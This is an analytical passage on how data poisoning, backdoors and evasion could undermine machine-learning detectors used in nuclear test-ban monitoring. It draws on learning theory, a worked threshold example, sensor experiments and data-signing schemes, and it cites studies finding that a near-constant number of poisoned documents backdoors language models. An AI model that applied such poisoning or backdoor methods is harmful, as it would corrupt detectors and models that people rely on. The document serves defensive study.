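Most of this theory builds on a model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Servedio (2025) explains the basic version in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. A learner receives random examples with correct labels and has to find a rule that is probably approximately correct, meaning that with high probability it mislabels at most a small share of new examples from the same source.

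Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, add an attacker. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a fixed chance that the attacker supplies it, and the attacker may supply anything, including a real record with a false label or an invented record. They prove that a learner can guarantee an error below e only if the corrupted share of the examples stays below

e / (1 + e).

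For small e, this is almost e. A detector that must be right 90% of the time can tolerate at most about 9% corrupted examples.

The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same training data. In a simplified version, one event in 100 has a certain unusual waveform, and these events are explosions in one world and earthquakes in the other. For every 100 honest examples, the attacker adds one with the unusual waveform and the wrong label. In both worlds, the resulting 101 examples include one that links the waveform to explosions and one that links it to earthquakes. Whichever label the learner gives the waveform is wrong in one of the worlds, where the learner misjudges 1% of all events. The corrupted share is 1/101, or 0.01/1.01. More data would not help, because the number of false examples grows in proportion to the number of honest ones.

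A detector that always reports "no explosion" is wrong only about explosions, so its error equals the base rate. For the 2013 events, that is 1/42,782, or 0.0023%. A learned detector can guarantee a lower error only if the corrupted share of the data stays below roughly the same figure. In the worst case, then, the false examples must be fewer than the real explosions. That allows less than one false example in the 2013 data, and fewer than six in 25 years of reviewed bulletins, which contain six declared tests among some 760,000 events.

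This calculation uses the overall error, as does *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which restates the limit in that form. Kearns and Li themselves measure the error separately for each class and let the learner draw explosions and other events from separate pools. By their measure, always answering "no explosion" fails completely, because it gets every explosion wrong. A detector that must recognise 90% of explosions then needs a pool of explosion examples with less than about 9% corruption. That limit is far higher than 2 in 100,000, but the pool is tiny. One false example added to six real explosions makes up 14% of the pool.

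With so few explosions, even an honest disagreement about one label could matter. The United States says China carried out a nuclear test in June 2020. Anyone labelling a training set from these years would have to decide whether to count it, which would bring the number of explosions from six to seven.

The exact limit depends on whether the attacker can choose which examples to corrupt. In Kearns and Li's model, the attacker can replace only randomly selected examples. Blanc and colleagues also consider an attacker who sees the whole data set before picking which examples to corrupt. The best achievable error is then twice the corrupted share, so the tolerable share falls to about e/2. This attacker can do more damage because each change can remove a real explosion as well as add a false example. If someone relabels three of six similar explosions as earthquakes, three examples are left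 under each label. An insider with access to the archive could choose examples this way. A host state is more restricted because it can alter only what its own stations record.

Servedio gives the limit for random corruption as 2e/(1+2e), about twice Kearns and Li's figure. A learner that tosses a coin on each disputed event gets half of them right, which explains a factor of this size. With six explosions, a factor of two makes little difference to the defender.

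### What the limit assumes

Kearns and Li's limit is a worst-case result. It shows that some sets of events would make every learner fail, but not that seismic events are such a set. In the proof, the learner has no information about which of the two worlds is more plausible. Seismologists usually have some, because they understand why explosions and earthquakes produce different waves.

The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the true rule, the distribution of events and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. A real attacker who lacked some of this would probably need more false examples.

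Another assumption that favours the defender is that new events come from the same source as the training examples. Servedio illustrates how this can fail with an animal that has learned which plants to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. A detector trained only on the six tests at Punggye-ri would be in the same position if a test took place anywhere else, even if no one had tampered with the data.

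Staying below the limit does not guarantee success either. Kearns and Li show that one simple strategy, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, works if the corrupted share is below e/4 and there are enough examples. Closer to the limit, the number of examples becomes a problem. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner needs on the order of

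e/Δ² + d/Δ

examples. Here Δ is the gap between the actual corrupted share and the limit. The letter d stands for the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the available rules are: it is the largest number of examples that they can label in every possible way. A single threshold on a single measurement has a VC dimension of 1, while a neural network's is usually very large.

If the corrupted share is half the limit for 2013, the first term is about 170,000 events, or four years of bulletins at that year's rate. With a modest d of 10, the second term adds about 860,000 events, or another 20 years. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. But they suggest a detector with no outside knowledge might need decades of data even when the corruption is well below the limit.

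### The lethal dose conjecture

Someone who wants to hide one nuclear test cares little about the detector's error on other events. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who knows which event the detector will have to judge and can replace a share η of the training set. If some available rule is perfect on clean data, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to d × η, where d measures the learner's flexibility. More flexible learners are therefore more exposed to this attack.

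*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 coins, each with its own bias, that appear equally often in a training set. An attacker who can change 0.1% of all throws can change 10% of the throws of one coin by concentrating every change on it. The same arithmetic applies if the coins are replaced by 100 seismic regions. Detection of a test in one region depends on the corrupted share of that region's data, which can be much higher than the share for the whole data set.

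Chornomaz and colleagues also analyse tasks where no rule is perfect, which is more realistic because some explosions and earthquakes look alike. The additional error then grows with the square root of d × η, so a product of 0.1 gives about 0.3, leaving out constants. This result requires a learner that makes some choices at random. Hanneke and colleagues showed that a small amount of poisoning can push the error of any fully predictable learner close to 100% in such tasks.

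Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a more general rule. Suppose that even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to judge a certain event correctly. Then, they conjecture, no learner with a training set of N examples can tolerate more than about

N / n

poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor. The attacker knows what clean data look like and can both add and remove examples. The idea behind the rule is that if N/n of the examples are bad, a random batch of n contains one bad example on average. A learner that needs a clean batch can no longer count on getting one.

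The reviewed bulletins contain 760,000 events, about 127,000 for each declared test. A detector that has to see at least one real explosion therefore needs about 127,000 events, and under the rule, the lethal dose is about six false events. If the detector needs to see three explosions, the dose falls to two.

Wang and colleagues back the conjecture with three idealised tasks:

- In the easiest, the learner can already sort the examples into k groups and has only to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes about k examples, and corrupting about 1/k of the training set makes it impossible.
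- In the hardest, the learner has to memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs. It needs about m examples, and corrupting about 1/m of the set is enough.
- In the third, each class forms a round cloud of points with a normal distribution. Again, the proofs give a number of clean examples and a corrupted share that are inversely proportional.

They also prove two more general theorems about pairs of data sources. Suppose δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any event. If δ is small, telling the sources apart takes at least about 1/δ examples. An attacker can make one source look exactly like the other by changing, on average, a share δ of the examples. These theorems support the conjecture but don't prove it, because telling the sources apart may take many more than 1/δ examples.

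The conjecture seems too pessimistic for very noisy tasks, such as finding out which side a slightly biased coin favours. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, this takes on the order of 10,000 unaltered throws, so the conjecture would put the lethal dose at around 0.01% of the throws. But an attacker has to change about 1% of them to hide the bias. The conjecture works better as a rough guide where each kind of event has one correct label.

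Under the conjecture, each event has its own lethal dose, which seems right. A large explosion with typical waves may be hard to hide by poisoning, while hiding a small one that already resembles an earthquake may take very little false data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, also found in experiments that targets differ in this way, so an average success rate can mislead. They suggest that defenders find the most vulnerable cases in advance and protect those first.

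Backdoors are the extreme case because clean data hardly ever contain the trigger, so there may be no clean examples to contradict the poisoned ones. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear models and small neural networks. Large models need more, but the number does not necessarily grow with the amount of training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, although the largest had more than 20 times as much training data as the smallest.

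Rarity also makes backdoor attacks more effective. *RPP* (2026) describes tests in which attackers added a trigger to examples from rare classes and relabelled them as the most common class. With the same number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more often when the classes were more unequal in size.

### Why overall accuracy hides the damage

Engineers often judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of all test events that it gets right. This can be split into two parts:

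accuracy = (share of explosions × accuracy on explosions) + (share of other events × accuracy on other events)

An attack that affects only explosions leaves the detector's accuracy on other events unchanged. Correctly recognised explosions contribute at most their share of all events to overall accuracy, so destroying the detector's ability to recognise them lowers overall accuracy by at most that share. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) uses this bound to explain how a traffic-sound classifier could misclassify nearly all trucks as cars while its accuracy appeared unchanged.

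Missing all six explosions among 760,000 events would lower a detector's accuracy by at most about 0.0008 percentage points. If engineers test a detector with 90% accuracy on 10,000 random events, chance alone typically shifts the result by about 0.3 percentage points, almost 400 times as much. A random test set of that size would probably contain no explosions at all.

Reporting the results for explosions separately works as a remedy when there are enough explosions, but six give limited reassurance. A detector that recognises only 61% of explosions would still get all six right about one time in 20. Engineers also need separate examples for training and testing, so every explosion they set aside for testing makes the training set smaller.

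The bound does not cover attacks that reduce accuracy on the other classes. Earthquakes make up most of the data, so a detector that starts misclassifying them as explosions shows a visible drop in overall accuracy.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector relies on a single waveform measure that averages 0 for earthquakes and 1 for explosions. In both classes the values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The detector learns the two averages from labelled examples, sets its threshold halfway between them, at 0.5, and classifies anything higher as an explosion. With clean data it wrongly flags 4.8% of earthquakes and misses 4.8% of explosions.

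The training set contains tens of thousands of earthquakes and six explosions. An attacker now labels six typical earthquakes as explosions. Losing six examples does not noticeably change the earthquake average, but the explosion average becomes

(6 × 1 + 6 × 0) / 12 = 0.5

and the threshold drops to 0.25. The detector now flags 20% of earthquakes. The table compares this attack with some others.

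| Change to the training data | Explosion average | Threshold | Earthquakes flagged | Explosions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| One earthquake labelled as an explosion | 0.86 | 0.43 | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| Six earthquakes labelled as explosions | 0.50 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.6% |
| The three least typical explosions labelled as earthquakes | 1.21 | 0.61 | 2.2% | 9.4% |
| Six invented explosions with an average of 2 added | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.6% | 20% |

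Labelling earthquakes as explosions makes the detector better at finding explosions, because it lowers the threshold for classifying any event as one. It also causes more false alarms. In a year with 30,000 reviewed events, the six false labels would produce about 4,600 extra false alarms, or 13 a day. This would suit someone who wanted to discredit the system or keep its analysts busy, but it would be a poor way to hide a test, and people would soon notice.

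Relabelling real explosions as earthquakes does harm mainly by removing examples from the explosion class, since the earthquake class is so large that the additions hardly affect its average. If the attacker relabels three of the six explosions at random, the average of the remaining three stays near 1 and the threshold near 0.5, although both now depend on only three examples. If the attacker picks the three that look most like earthquakes, the remaining ones have a typical average of 1.21. The detector then misses about twice as many explosions as before. It also raises fewer false alarms, a change few users would complain about. If the attacker relabels all six, no examples of explosions remain for training the detector.

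The last row shows that false explosions can also hide real ones if the false ones look more like explosions than the real ones do. The altered simulation described earlier, which made every xenon sample a day too young, would have this effect.

The midpoint rule is fragile because it reduces each class to one average. In the same example, the honest data would outweigh the false labels if the detector instead compared how often each value occurs in each class, giving the two classes equal weight. After the attacker adds the six false labels, half of the examples in the explosion class cluster around 0 and half around 1. Near 0, the earthquake class is still twice as dense as the explosion class, so the detector still classifies events there as earthquakes and its threshold stays at exactly 0.5.

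So false examples do little damage where honest ones are plentiful, if the detector can use the honest ones properly. They do much more among events that resemble explosions, where honest examples are scarce and where the attacker in Kearns and Li's proof puts the false ones. In practice, 12 examples would be too few to estimate the shape of the explosion class this well, so a real detector would fall between the two.

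### What physics, archives and simulations can add

The theory assumes the defender has little information beyond labelled examples. Monitoring organisations have other knowledge, and most of the good objections to the argument rely on it.

Physics is probably the most useful kind of prior knowledge. Explosions tend to produce strong P-waves relative to their S-waves regardless of the training labels, so a detector based on this ratio does not have to learn whether a high or low value indicates an explosion. A rule with one threshold also has the lowest VC dimension a useful rule can have, and Hanneke and colleagues' result suggests that it would suffer much less from targeted poisoning than a flexible network. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (2022) combines such features with a neural network.

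But the threshold usually still comes from labelled data. *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination* (2024) compares several designs, including a small network that takes only the ratio as input and learns the threshold. False labels could shift that threshold much as they did in the worked example. Seismologists could avoid this by setting the threshold from theory or from a trusted set of explosions. However, using a physics-based ratio doesn't protect against an attacker who can change the measured waves, because the detector would then apply the correct formula to false measurements.

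The next objection is that six explosions is unfairly few, because recordings of many older tests survive. *Enhancing the Nuclear Explosions Waveform Repository*, by Oancea, Kung and colleagues, describes an archive that lists 2,157 explosions and has waveforms for 1,109 of them, up from 677 in 2023. The archive holds 147,486 waveforms from 330 stations.

If the worked example had 1,109 real explosions instead of six, six false labels would raise the share of earthquakes flagged only from 4.8% to 4.9%. The attacker would need 1,109 false labels to raise it to 20%. The attacker would also struggle to relabel the historical tests undetected, because their dates and locations are well documented and many institutes have their own lists.

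The number of useful examples is smaller than it looks, though. The older recordings are digitized copies of paper or magnetic tape records, often from stations outside today's network. They also provide little information about how a small, muffled test at a new site would look. A detector that treats each region separately may have only a few relevant explosions to learn from, or none.

The archive could also become a target. Its managers merge data from several institutions and invite others to contribute. One collection, from the British seismological centre at Blacknest, supplied 60,740 waveforms, about 41% of the total. Before adding a data set, the managers compare the expected arrival time with the signal and look for gaps and noise. These checks should catch crude errors, but would be less likely to catch a small change in the relative strength of the P- and S-waves, which doesn't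 affect the first arrival time. Comparing the data with the contributing institution's originals could reveal changes made after the data left the institution, but not changes the institution made itself.

A detector trained only to minimise its overall error tends to ignore rare events. With the base rate of the reviewed bulletins, the best threshold in the worked example would be about 1.56, and the detector would miss 97% of explosions even without an attack. Engineers therefore use class weighting, which makes each explosion count for more in training, or they add more copies of each explosion to the training data. This makes the detector useful again, but false explosions get the same extra weight as real ones. If six explosions have to balance 760,000 other events, every example labelled "explosion" counts about 127,000 times as much as one labelled "earthquake".

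Actual training sets do this on a smaller scale. *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination* describes cutting 21 slightly different time windows from each explosion record and five from each earthquake record. An earthquake record falsely labeled "explosion" would enter the training set 21 times, while an explosion record falsely labeled "earthquake" would enter only five times. The weighting therefore gives some protection against false "earthquake" labels but makes false "explosion" labels more harmful.

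A large number of explosion records can also come from a small number of explosions. *Deep Convolutional Autoencoders as Generic Feature Extractors in Seismological Applications* (2021) uses 97,280 training examples of explosions, which came from 9,728 recordings of a few dozen chemical blasts. On average, one blast accounts for well over a thousand examples. A wrong label on a single recording would hardly matter, but a wrong label in the list of blasts would spread to every recording of that blast and every training example made from those recordings.

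Simulation can supply any number of explosions, at any site and depth. Ten thousand simulated explosions would easily outweigh six false labels, provided the simulation is sound. If the attacker can change the simulation, this defence fails more completely than any other, because one altered parameter affects all 10,000 examples.

Controlled chemical blasts avoid part of this problem, since the people who set them off know what happened and instruments record real waves. EarthScope's *nuclear explosion monitoring gets new dataset* describes a benchmark dataset by Rodd and colleagues and notes that few comprehensive sets of well-characterised explosions exist. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports an American blast meant to imitate a nuclear test muffled by an underground cavity. Such experiments could fill the gap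 left by the historical archive, but they produce only a few events at a time. If one country runs the experiment and keeps the original data, others have to trust its account, except for any part they can check because their own stations recorded the blast.

Finally, a detector can be trained without explosion examples. It learns what normal background looks like and flags whatever does not fit. This seems to remove the problem of rarity, because ordinary events are plentiful and relabelling explosions cannot harm the detector as long as they stay out of the background data.

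Kearns and Li's second theorem shows that learners that see only one kind of example can tolerate even less corruption than those that see both. For example, there might be 11 unusual kinds of waveform. Ten occur naturally, each making up 1% of the background, and the eleventh comes only from explosions. The learner does not know which is which. If the attacker adds the eleventh kind to the background data until it also makes up about 1%, all 11 are equally common and the learner cannot tell which one comes from explosions. Corrupting about 1% of the data is therefore enough to defeat the learner. For the same target error of 10%, the figure in the first theorem is about 9%.

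The attacker therefore only has to match the frequency of the rarest pattern that the detector must accept as normal, rather than outnumber the whole background. If a natural kind of event occurs ten times a year and the detector must not flag it, ten planted events a year could make an explosion-like pattern look just as ordinary, even among more than 40,000 other events. As with physics, this defence fails if the attacker can access the measurements. That is easier for xenon, where one instrument may be enough, than for seismic events, which other countries also record.

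## Experiments: poisoning detectors trained on sensor signals

No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons NET-VISA or any other model trained on IMS data. The same seems true of seismic phase pickers (models that mark when waves arrive), classifiers that separate explosions from earthquakes, infrasound models and gamma-spectrum classifiers. The nearest evidence comes from evasion tests on seismic and radiation models and from studies of accidental errors in seismic labels. Poisoning experiments exist for traffic sounds, a water plant, reactor software and language models.

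### Evasion tests on seismic and radiation models

A 2020 conference talk, *Towards robust, reliable earthquake detection with deep neural networks*, comes closest to an attack on a seismic monitoring model. The speaker applied evasion techniques to trained earthquake detectors that other researchers had published, and found weaknesses. The talk is evidence that an attacker can fool such detectors, but the abstract gives no success rates to show how easily.

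A toy calculation shows why evasion works on long recordings. Suppose a detector takes 6,000 measurements (one minute of data at 100 per second), multiplies each by a weight of +1 or −1, and adds up the results. Random noise of size 0.01 mostly cancels out and shifts the total by about

0.01 × √6,000 ≈ 0.8.

An attacker who knows the weights can give every change the matching sign, which shifts the total by

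0.01 × 6,000 = 60.

Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but many share this weakness to some degree. To exploit it, the attacker has to control individual measurements. Nobody can shape the ground motion from an explosion that finely, so in practice the attacker would have to alter the digital record at every station whose data could reveal the event.

*Application of adversarial learning for identification of radionuclides in gamma-ray spectra* describes an evasion test on a neural network that identifies radioactive isotopes. The researchers trained the network on simulated spectra and tested it on real data from a cadmium telluride detector. They could fool it with deliberate changes that were small compared with ordinary counting noise. A channel that averages 100 counts typically varies by about 10 between measurements, so adding or removing a few counts in many channels would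 not look odd to an analyst.

This result is more worrying for test-ban monitoring than the seismic one, because a single station may be the only one to detect a xenon plume. For now it applies mainly to software that might one day replace the IDC's conventional programs. *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) shows that evasion also works on vibration sensors in factories.

In all these tests the training data stayed clean. They therefore provide no estimate of how many false training examples an attacker would need.

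### Honest mistakes in seismic labels

Seismologists have measured how often their data are mislabeled by accident. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza (2025), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Seismological Machine Learning Datasets*, checked 8.6 million examples from eight public data sets. They ran PhaseNet and a second neural network, EQTransformer, on the recordings and looked for cases where the models' combined output contradicted the label. The average error rate across the data sets was 3.9%, ranging from almost zero in a carefully checked Stanford collection to 8% in an Italian one. The rate rises to about 5.5% when every earthquake example is weighted equally, because some of the largest data sets had among the highest error rates.

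The most common fault was an extra, unlabelled earthquake in the recording. The true error rate is probably higher, because Aguilar Suarez and Beroza counted only faults they could reliably find automatically, and the two models had learned from flawed labels.

Mistakes about event type matter more for test-ban monitoring and are harder to settle. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) reports a check of a catalogue from the US Pacific Northwest, in which a classifier gave a different label to 608 events catalogued as explosions. For 17 of these, it did so with high confidence at more than two stations, and six analysts reviewed those 17. They unanimously called five earthquakes and four explosions, but were not unanimous on the other eight. The resulting estimate is that 0.3% to 6% of the explosion labels are wrong.

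Errors this common make poisoning somewhat harder to recognize. If someone falsified 0.1% of the labels in a typical public data set, it would contain about 40 honest mistakes for every falsified label. A good audit might still find the falsified labels, but the auditors would have little reason to suspect that they were deliberate.

It is less clear how much harm wrong labels do. In *Learning Earthquake Wave Arrival Time Picking from Labels with Inaccuracies*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding random timing errors to the training labels of two phase pickers, PhaseNet and SeisT. They used 10,685 recordings of tiny tremors from three Chinese coal mines, trained on 80% of them, and left the test labels unchanged. They repeated each training run five times and counted a pick as correct if it fell within a set tolerance of 20 to 100 milliseconds.

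When typical label errors were below about 150 milliseconds, the training methods performed similarly at the looser tolerances. When typical errors exceeded about 200 milliseconds, SeisT did worse with data augmentation (training on copies of each recording with added noise or gaps) than without it. Engineers often use augmentation to make models more robust, but here it seems to have made the wrong labels harder to overcome.

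Even so, the models worked despite surprisingly bad labels. Li and colleagues also developed a training method that compares each label with its waveform and corrects for apparent errors. With label errors of typically 900 milliseconds, SeisT trained this way reached an F1-score of 0.727 on recordings from a fourth mine that was not in its training data. That was 15.6% higher than with ordinary augmentation, whose results varied widely when the errors were even larger.

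Random errors are relatively harmless because they point in both directions. Across roughly 8,500 training recordings, errors of 900 milliseconds average out to about

900 / √8,500 ≈ 10 milliseconds.

An attacker could use a steady offset instead, as in the NET-VISA example. If every label were 200 milliseconds late, the model would learn to pick late no matter how many recordings it trained on. Li and colleagues also warn that systematic errors do the most damage, for example when one program's automatic picks are used as labels to train the next. Their experiment is therefore more useful for estimating the effects of careless labelling than those of deliberate poisoning.

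### The acoustic vehicle study

In the poisoning experiment most like a monitoring problem, Dahme used about 9,600 sound clips from road junctions in Melbourne, each containing one vehicle, to train a small neural network to sort vehicles into six classes. About 8,100 clips were of cars and only about 260 were of trucks, of which about 182 were in the training set. The imagined attacker could edit the label files, as a dishonest annotator or an insider could, and relabelled some of the truck clips in the training set as cars.

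Dahme trained the network three times at each level of poisoning, with these average results:

| Truck labels reportedly changed | Share of training trucks | Test trucks called cars | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | About 0% | 87.6% |
| 48 | 26% | 95.7% | 87.6% |
| 96 | 53% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| 192 | More than 100% | 95.7% | 86.4% |

In the main result, the detector almost stopped identifying trucks after 48 labels, or 0.5% of the data, were falsified, while its overall accuracy stayed the same. But always answering "car" would score about 84%, so the starting accuracy of 87.6% is weak. The last row also can't be correct as written, because it has the attacker relabeling 192 trucks when there are only about 182. The three counts are exactly 0.5%, 1% and 2% of 9,600, so they may be planned totals rather than counts of labels actually changed.

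The unchanged accuracy is puzzling. The test set probably held about 1,440 clips, 39 of them trucks. If the clean network had recognised most of those trucks, misclassifying nearly all of them after poisoning should have lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. Improvements on other vehicles may have offset the loss, or the clean network may already have been misclassifying the trucks, but as buses rather than cars.

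Another possibility is that the clean network already called most trucks cars. That would explain why accuracy did not change and why 48 false labels did as much damage as relabelling every truck. It would also fit a second experiment, in which Dahme added a small bright square to the poisoned sound images as a backdoor trigger. The network called 94.87% of test trucks cars whether or not they carried the square. Dahme attributes this to the shortage of clean trucks, so the trigger had no further effect. The main evidence against the simpler explanation is the clean rate of "about 0%", but the paper gives no confidence interval or results by class for it.

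The effect of 48 false labels may be milder, because they leave about 134 correctly labelled trucks in the training set, nearly three for every false one. In *Machine learning approaches to seismic event classification in the Ostrava region* (2025), a study of a Czech mining district, blasts made up less than 4% of test events, yet the best network mistook only about 27 of 450 blasts for mining tremors. Adding 25% more training events raised its average F1-score across classes only from 0.953 to 0.961. This suggests that a good classifier need not fail when it loses a quarter of a rare class, though the comparison is loose because a false label does more harm than a missing example.

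Suya, a machine learning researcher, argued in a talk that people overestimate the threat from poisoning. In tests with a leading attack method, even attackers who knew a lot about the model could do only limited damage to its performance on a whole subgroup of the data. This seems to conflict with Dahme's result, since trucks are such a subgroup. Suya considers evasion more dangerous than people had believed, even when the attacker can only query the model.

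The vehicle study's accuracy bound still shows that overall accuracy can hide the failure of a rare class. The claim that 0.5% false labels are enough needs a replication that reports how well the clean network recognised trucks. Even if that claim holds, 26% is the more useful figure for nuclear monitoring because it describes the class under attack. With six declared tests, 26% would be one or two events.

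### Detectors that retrain on their own readings

Some industrial plants use detectors that learn what normal readings look like and retrain as conditions change. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether an attacker who controls one sensor could teach such a detector to accept a false reading. The setting resembles the earlier xenon example.

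Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It raised an alarm when the reconstruction error was large throughout a short window. Only readings that caused no alarm went into the next round of training, so the attacker had to move the sensor's values in small steps. The researchers assumed the attacker knew the detector's parameters and retraining schedule.

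The first experiments used artificial signals that rose and fell between −0.5 and 0.5. The more effective of two attack methods could eventually get the detector to accept a reading 0.9 above the true value at the bottom of the wave. This took 12 to 85 blocks of false data, or 1.2 to 8.5 times the size of the original 10-block training set, depending on how long a stretch of signal the network examined at once. At the top of the wave, where a false reading would leave the normal range, the same method could achieve a shift of only 0.4.

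The researchers then tested both methods on recordings from a small water treatment plant that a Singapore university runs for security research. They simulated seven attacks, each falsifying the water level in a tank, and tried each with four detector settings. The simpler method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations and the other in 20. A single block of false data was often enough when the network examined only two time steps at once. With 30 time steps, the simpler method needed between 5 and 39 blocks. Across both methods, ten of the 11 failures occurred in tests with a stricter alarm threshold.

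Kravchik and colleagues conclude that these detectors have some natural resistance to poisoning, because feeding in false readings for a long time is hard to hide and the plant may change in the meantime. If a xenon detector trained on a year of readings behaved like the one in the artificial test, an attacker would have to falsify the station's data for one to nine years. This analogy is rough because xenon levels do not follow a regular wave, as the test signal did. They also ran the attacks on recorded data rather than in a working plant, and each step took too long to compute for real-time use.

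In the xenon example, a single reading was enough because engineers put it back into the training data after it set off an alarm. The water plant detector excluded such readings. How a monitoring organisation treats alarms its analysts have explained away may therefore matter more than which model it uses.

Experiments on power grids have produced similar results. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of that field, describes attacks in which false meter readings misled software for detecting electricity theft and bad measurements.

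### Machine learning in reactors

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear energy laboratory, has studied how attackers might subvert machine learning in reactors. Eggers and Sample (2020) addressed the general problem in *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data*, written for the US agency responsible for nuclear security. Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022) built working prototypes of attacks in *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*.

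The researchers were concerned about a new generation of small reactors that may run remotely or with little human help. Software in such a plant would have to recognise transients, which are sudden changes such as the loss of a coolant pump, and choose a response. The project gave teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University six attack scenarios, which included poisoning, backdoors, evasion and an attack on video surveillance of nuclear material. The teams worked partly with digital twins, computer models that imitate a real plant.

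Each team subverted a machine learning system, and the results included misclassified transients. This is useful evidence that standard attacks carry over from images and text to nuclear plant data. It is weaker evidence of how likely such an attack is to succeed against a working reactor, where operators also have conventional alarms and safety systems. Reactor transients are easier to simulate in large numbers than nuclear tests at unfamiliar sites.

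The surveillance scenario comes closest to the IAEA's work, although the agency uses cameras to check on a state, while a plant operator uses them to guard against thieves and insiders. Unlike the operator, a state under inspection might not want the system to work. Other researchers study reactor data from the defender's side. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), for example, covers the detection of false reactor signals.

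### Share or absolute number

Adding honest data helps a defender if the damage depends on the share of false examples in the training data, but much less if a fixed number of them is enough. The idea that a few might be enough goes back at least to *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), which describes planting a backdoor by adding a few samples to the training data, without access to the system itself.

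The clearest evidence on this question comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to poison the models, even when the poisoned share of the training data fell more than 20-fold.

This result might not carry over to a seismic or radionuclide model. Clean documents rarely contradict a backdoor, but correctly labelled records of similar events, if there are any, could counteract relabelled explosions. The trigger for a seismic backdoor would also have to appear in the recording of the later test, so the attacker would have to produce it in the ground or tamper with the station again at the right moment.

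Size and training routine also differ. A large language model has ample capacity to memorise a rare pattern, which a small network may lack. But language models are typically trained on most documents only once or a few times, while Dahme's network was trained on its whole dataset, false labels included, 20 times. Small size alone also doesn't make a model safe, since Peinemann and colleagues proved that one example can plant a backdoor in a linear model.

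Unlike the language-model experiments, none of the sensor experiments varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of false labels fixed. Seismologists could do this with the archive of more than 1,100 recorded explosions. They could train classifiers on 50, 200 and 1,000 of them, add the same few false labels each time, and count how many explosions each classifier missed at sites absent from its training data.

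## Authentication of station data and its limits

In the poisoning experiments, the attacker already had the ability to change the training data or the readings used to produce it. Test-ban monitoring makes such tampering harder by signing data at the station, so that recipients can tell whether anyone altered it in transit. The method grew out of work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, long before anyone trained a detector on the network's data.

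### Simmons's problem

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, considered a seismic sensor that one state, the monitor, uses to detect nuclear tests in another, the host. The monitor fears that the host will replace the record of a test with one of a quiet day. The host fears that the device will send out more than seismic data, so it wants to read every message before it leaves. Encryption would protect the monitor but stop the host from reading the messages, while sending them without any protection would let the host change them as well as read them.

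In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) calls the solution authentication without secrecy. The sender adds something the receiver expects, such as 16 zeros after a 48-bit reading, and encrypts the whole message. If someone forges an encrypted message without knowing the key, the chance that it will decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros is only 1 in 65,536 (2^16). The host gets a decryption key and uses it to check that the messages contain only the agreed data.

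A conventional cipher uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt, so a host that can read the messages can also forge them. The monitor could hand over each key only after the message has gone out, but the host would then have to let the message go before checking it. The problem gets worse with more parties. If all the states that have signed the test-ban treaty shared a station's secret key to check its data, any of them could forge the data.

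Public-key cryptography uses a private key to sign messages and a public key that can only check signatures. The sensor keeps the private key, and everyone else can have the public one. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing, so the host can read and check a message before it leaves but cannot forge one.

Signatures can also settle later disputes over who sent a message. Mukhortova and Afonin's *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* compares shared-key codes with signatures for on-site inspections. It lists non-repudiation among its requirements, meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. A shared-key code cannot prove to an outsider who sent the message, because the recipient could have produced the same code.

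A monitor that built the sensor and kept a copy of the private key could still invent evidence of a test. Simmons's 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* proposes linking two or more authentication channels, each supplied by a different party. Each party then has to trust only its own part, and an undetectable forgery requires all of them to collude. The paper presents this as a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of work. But it assumes that a suitable data acquisition system already exists and that cheating can only involve the data, for example by altering or resending them, so the solution does not cover a sensor fed a false signal.

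### A hidden channel in the signatures

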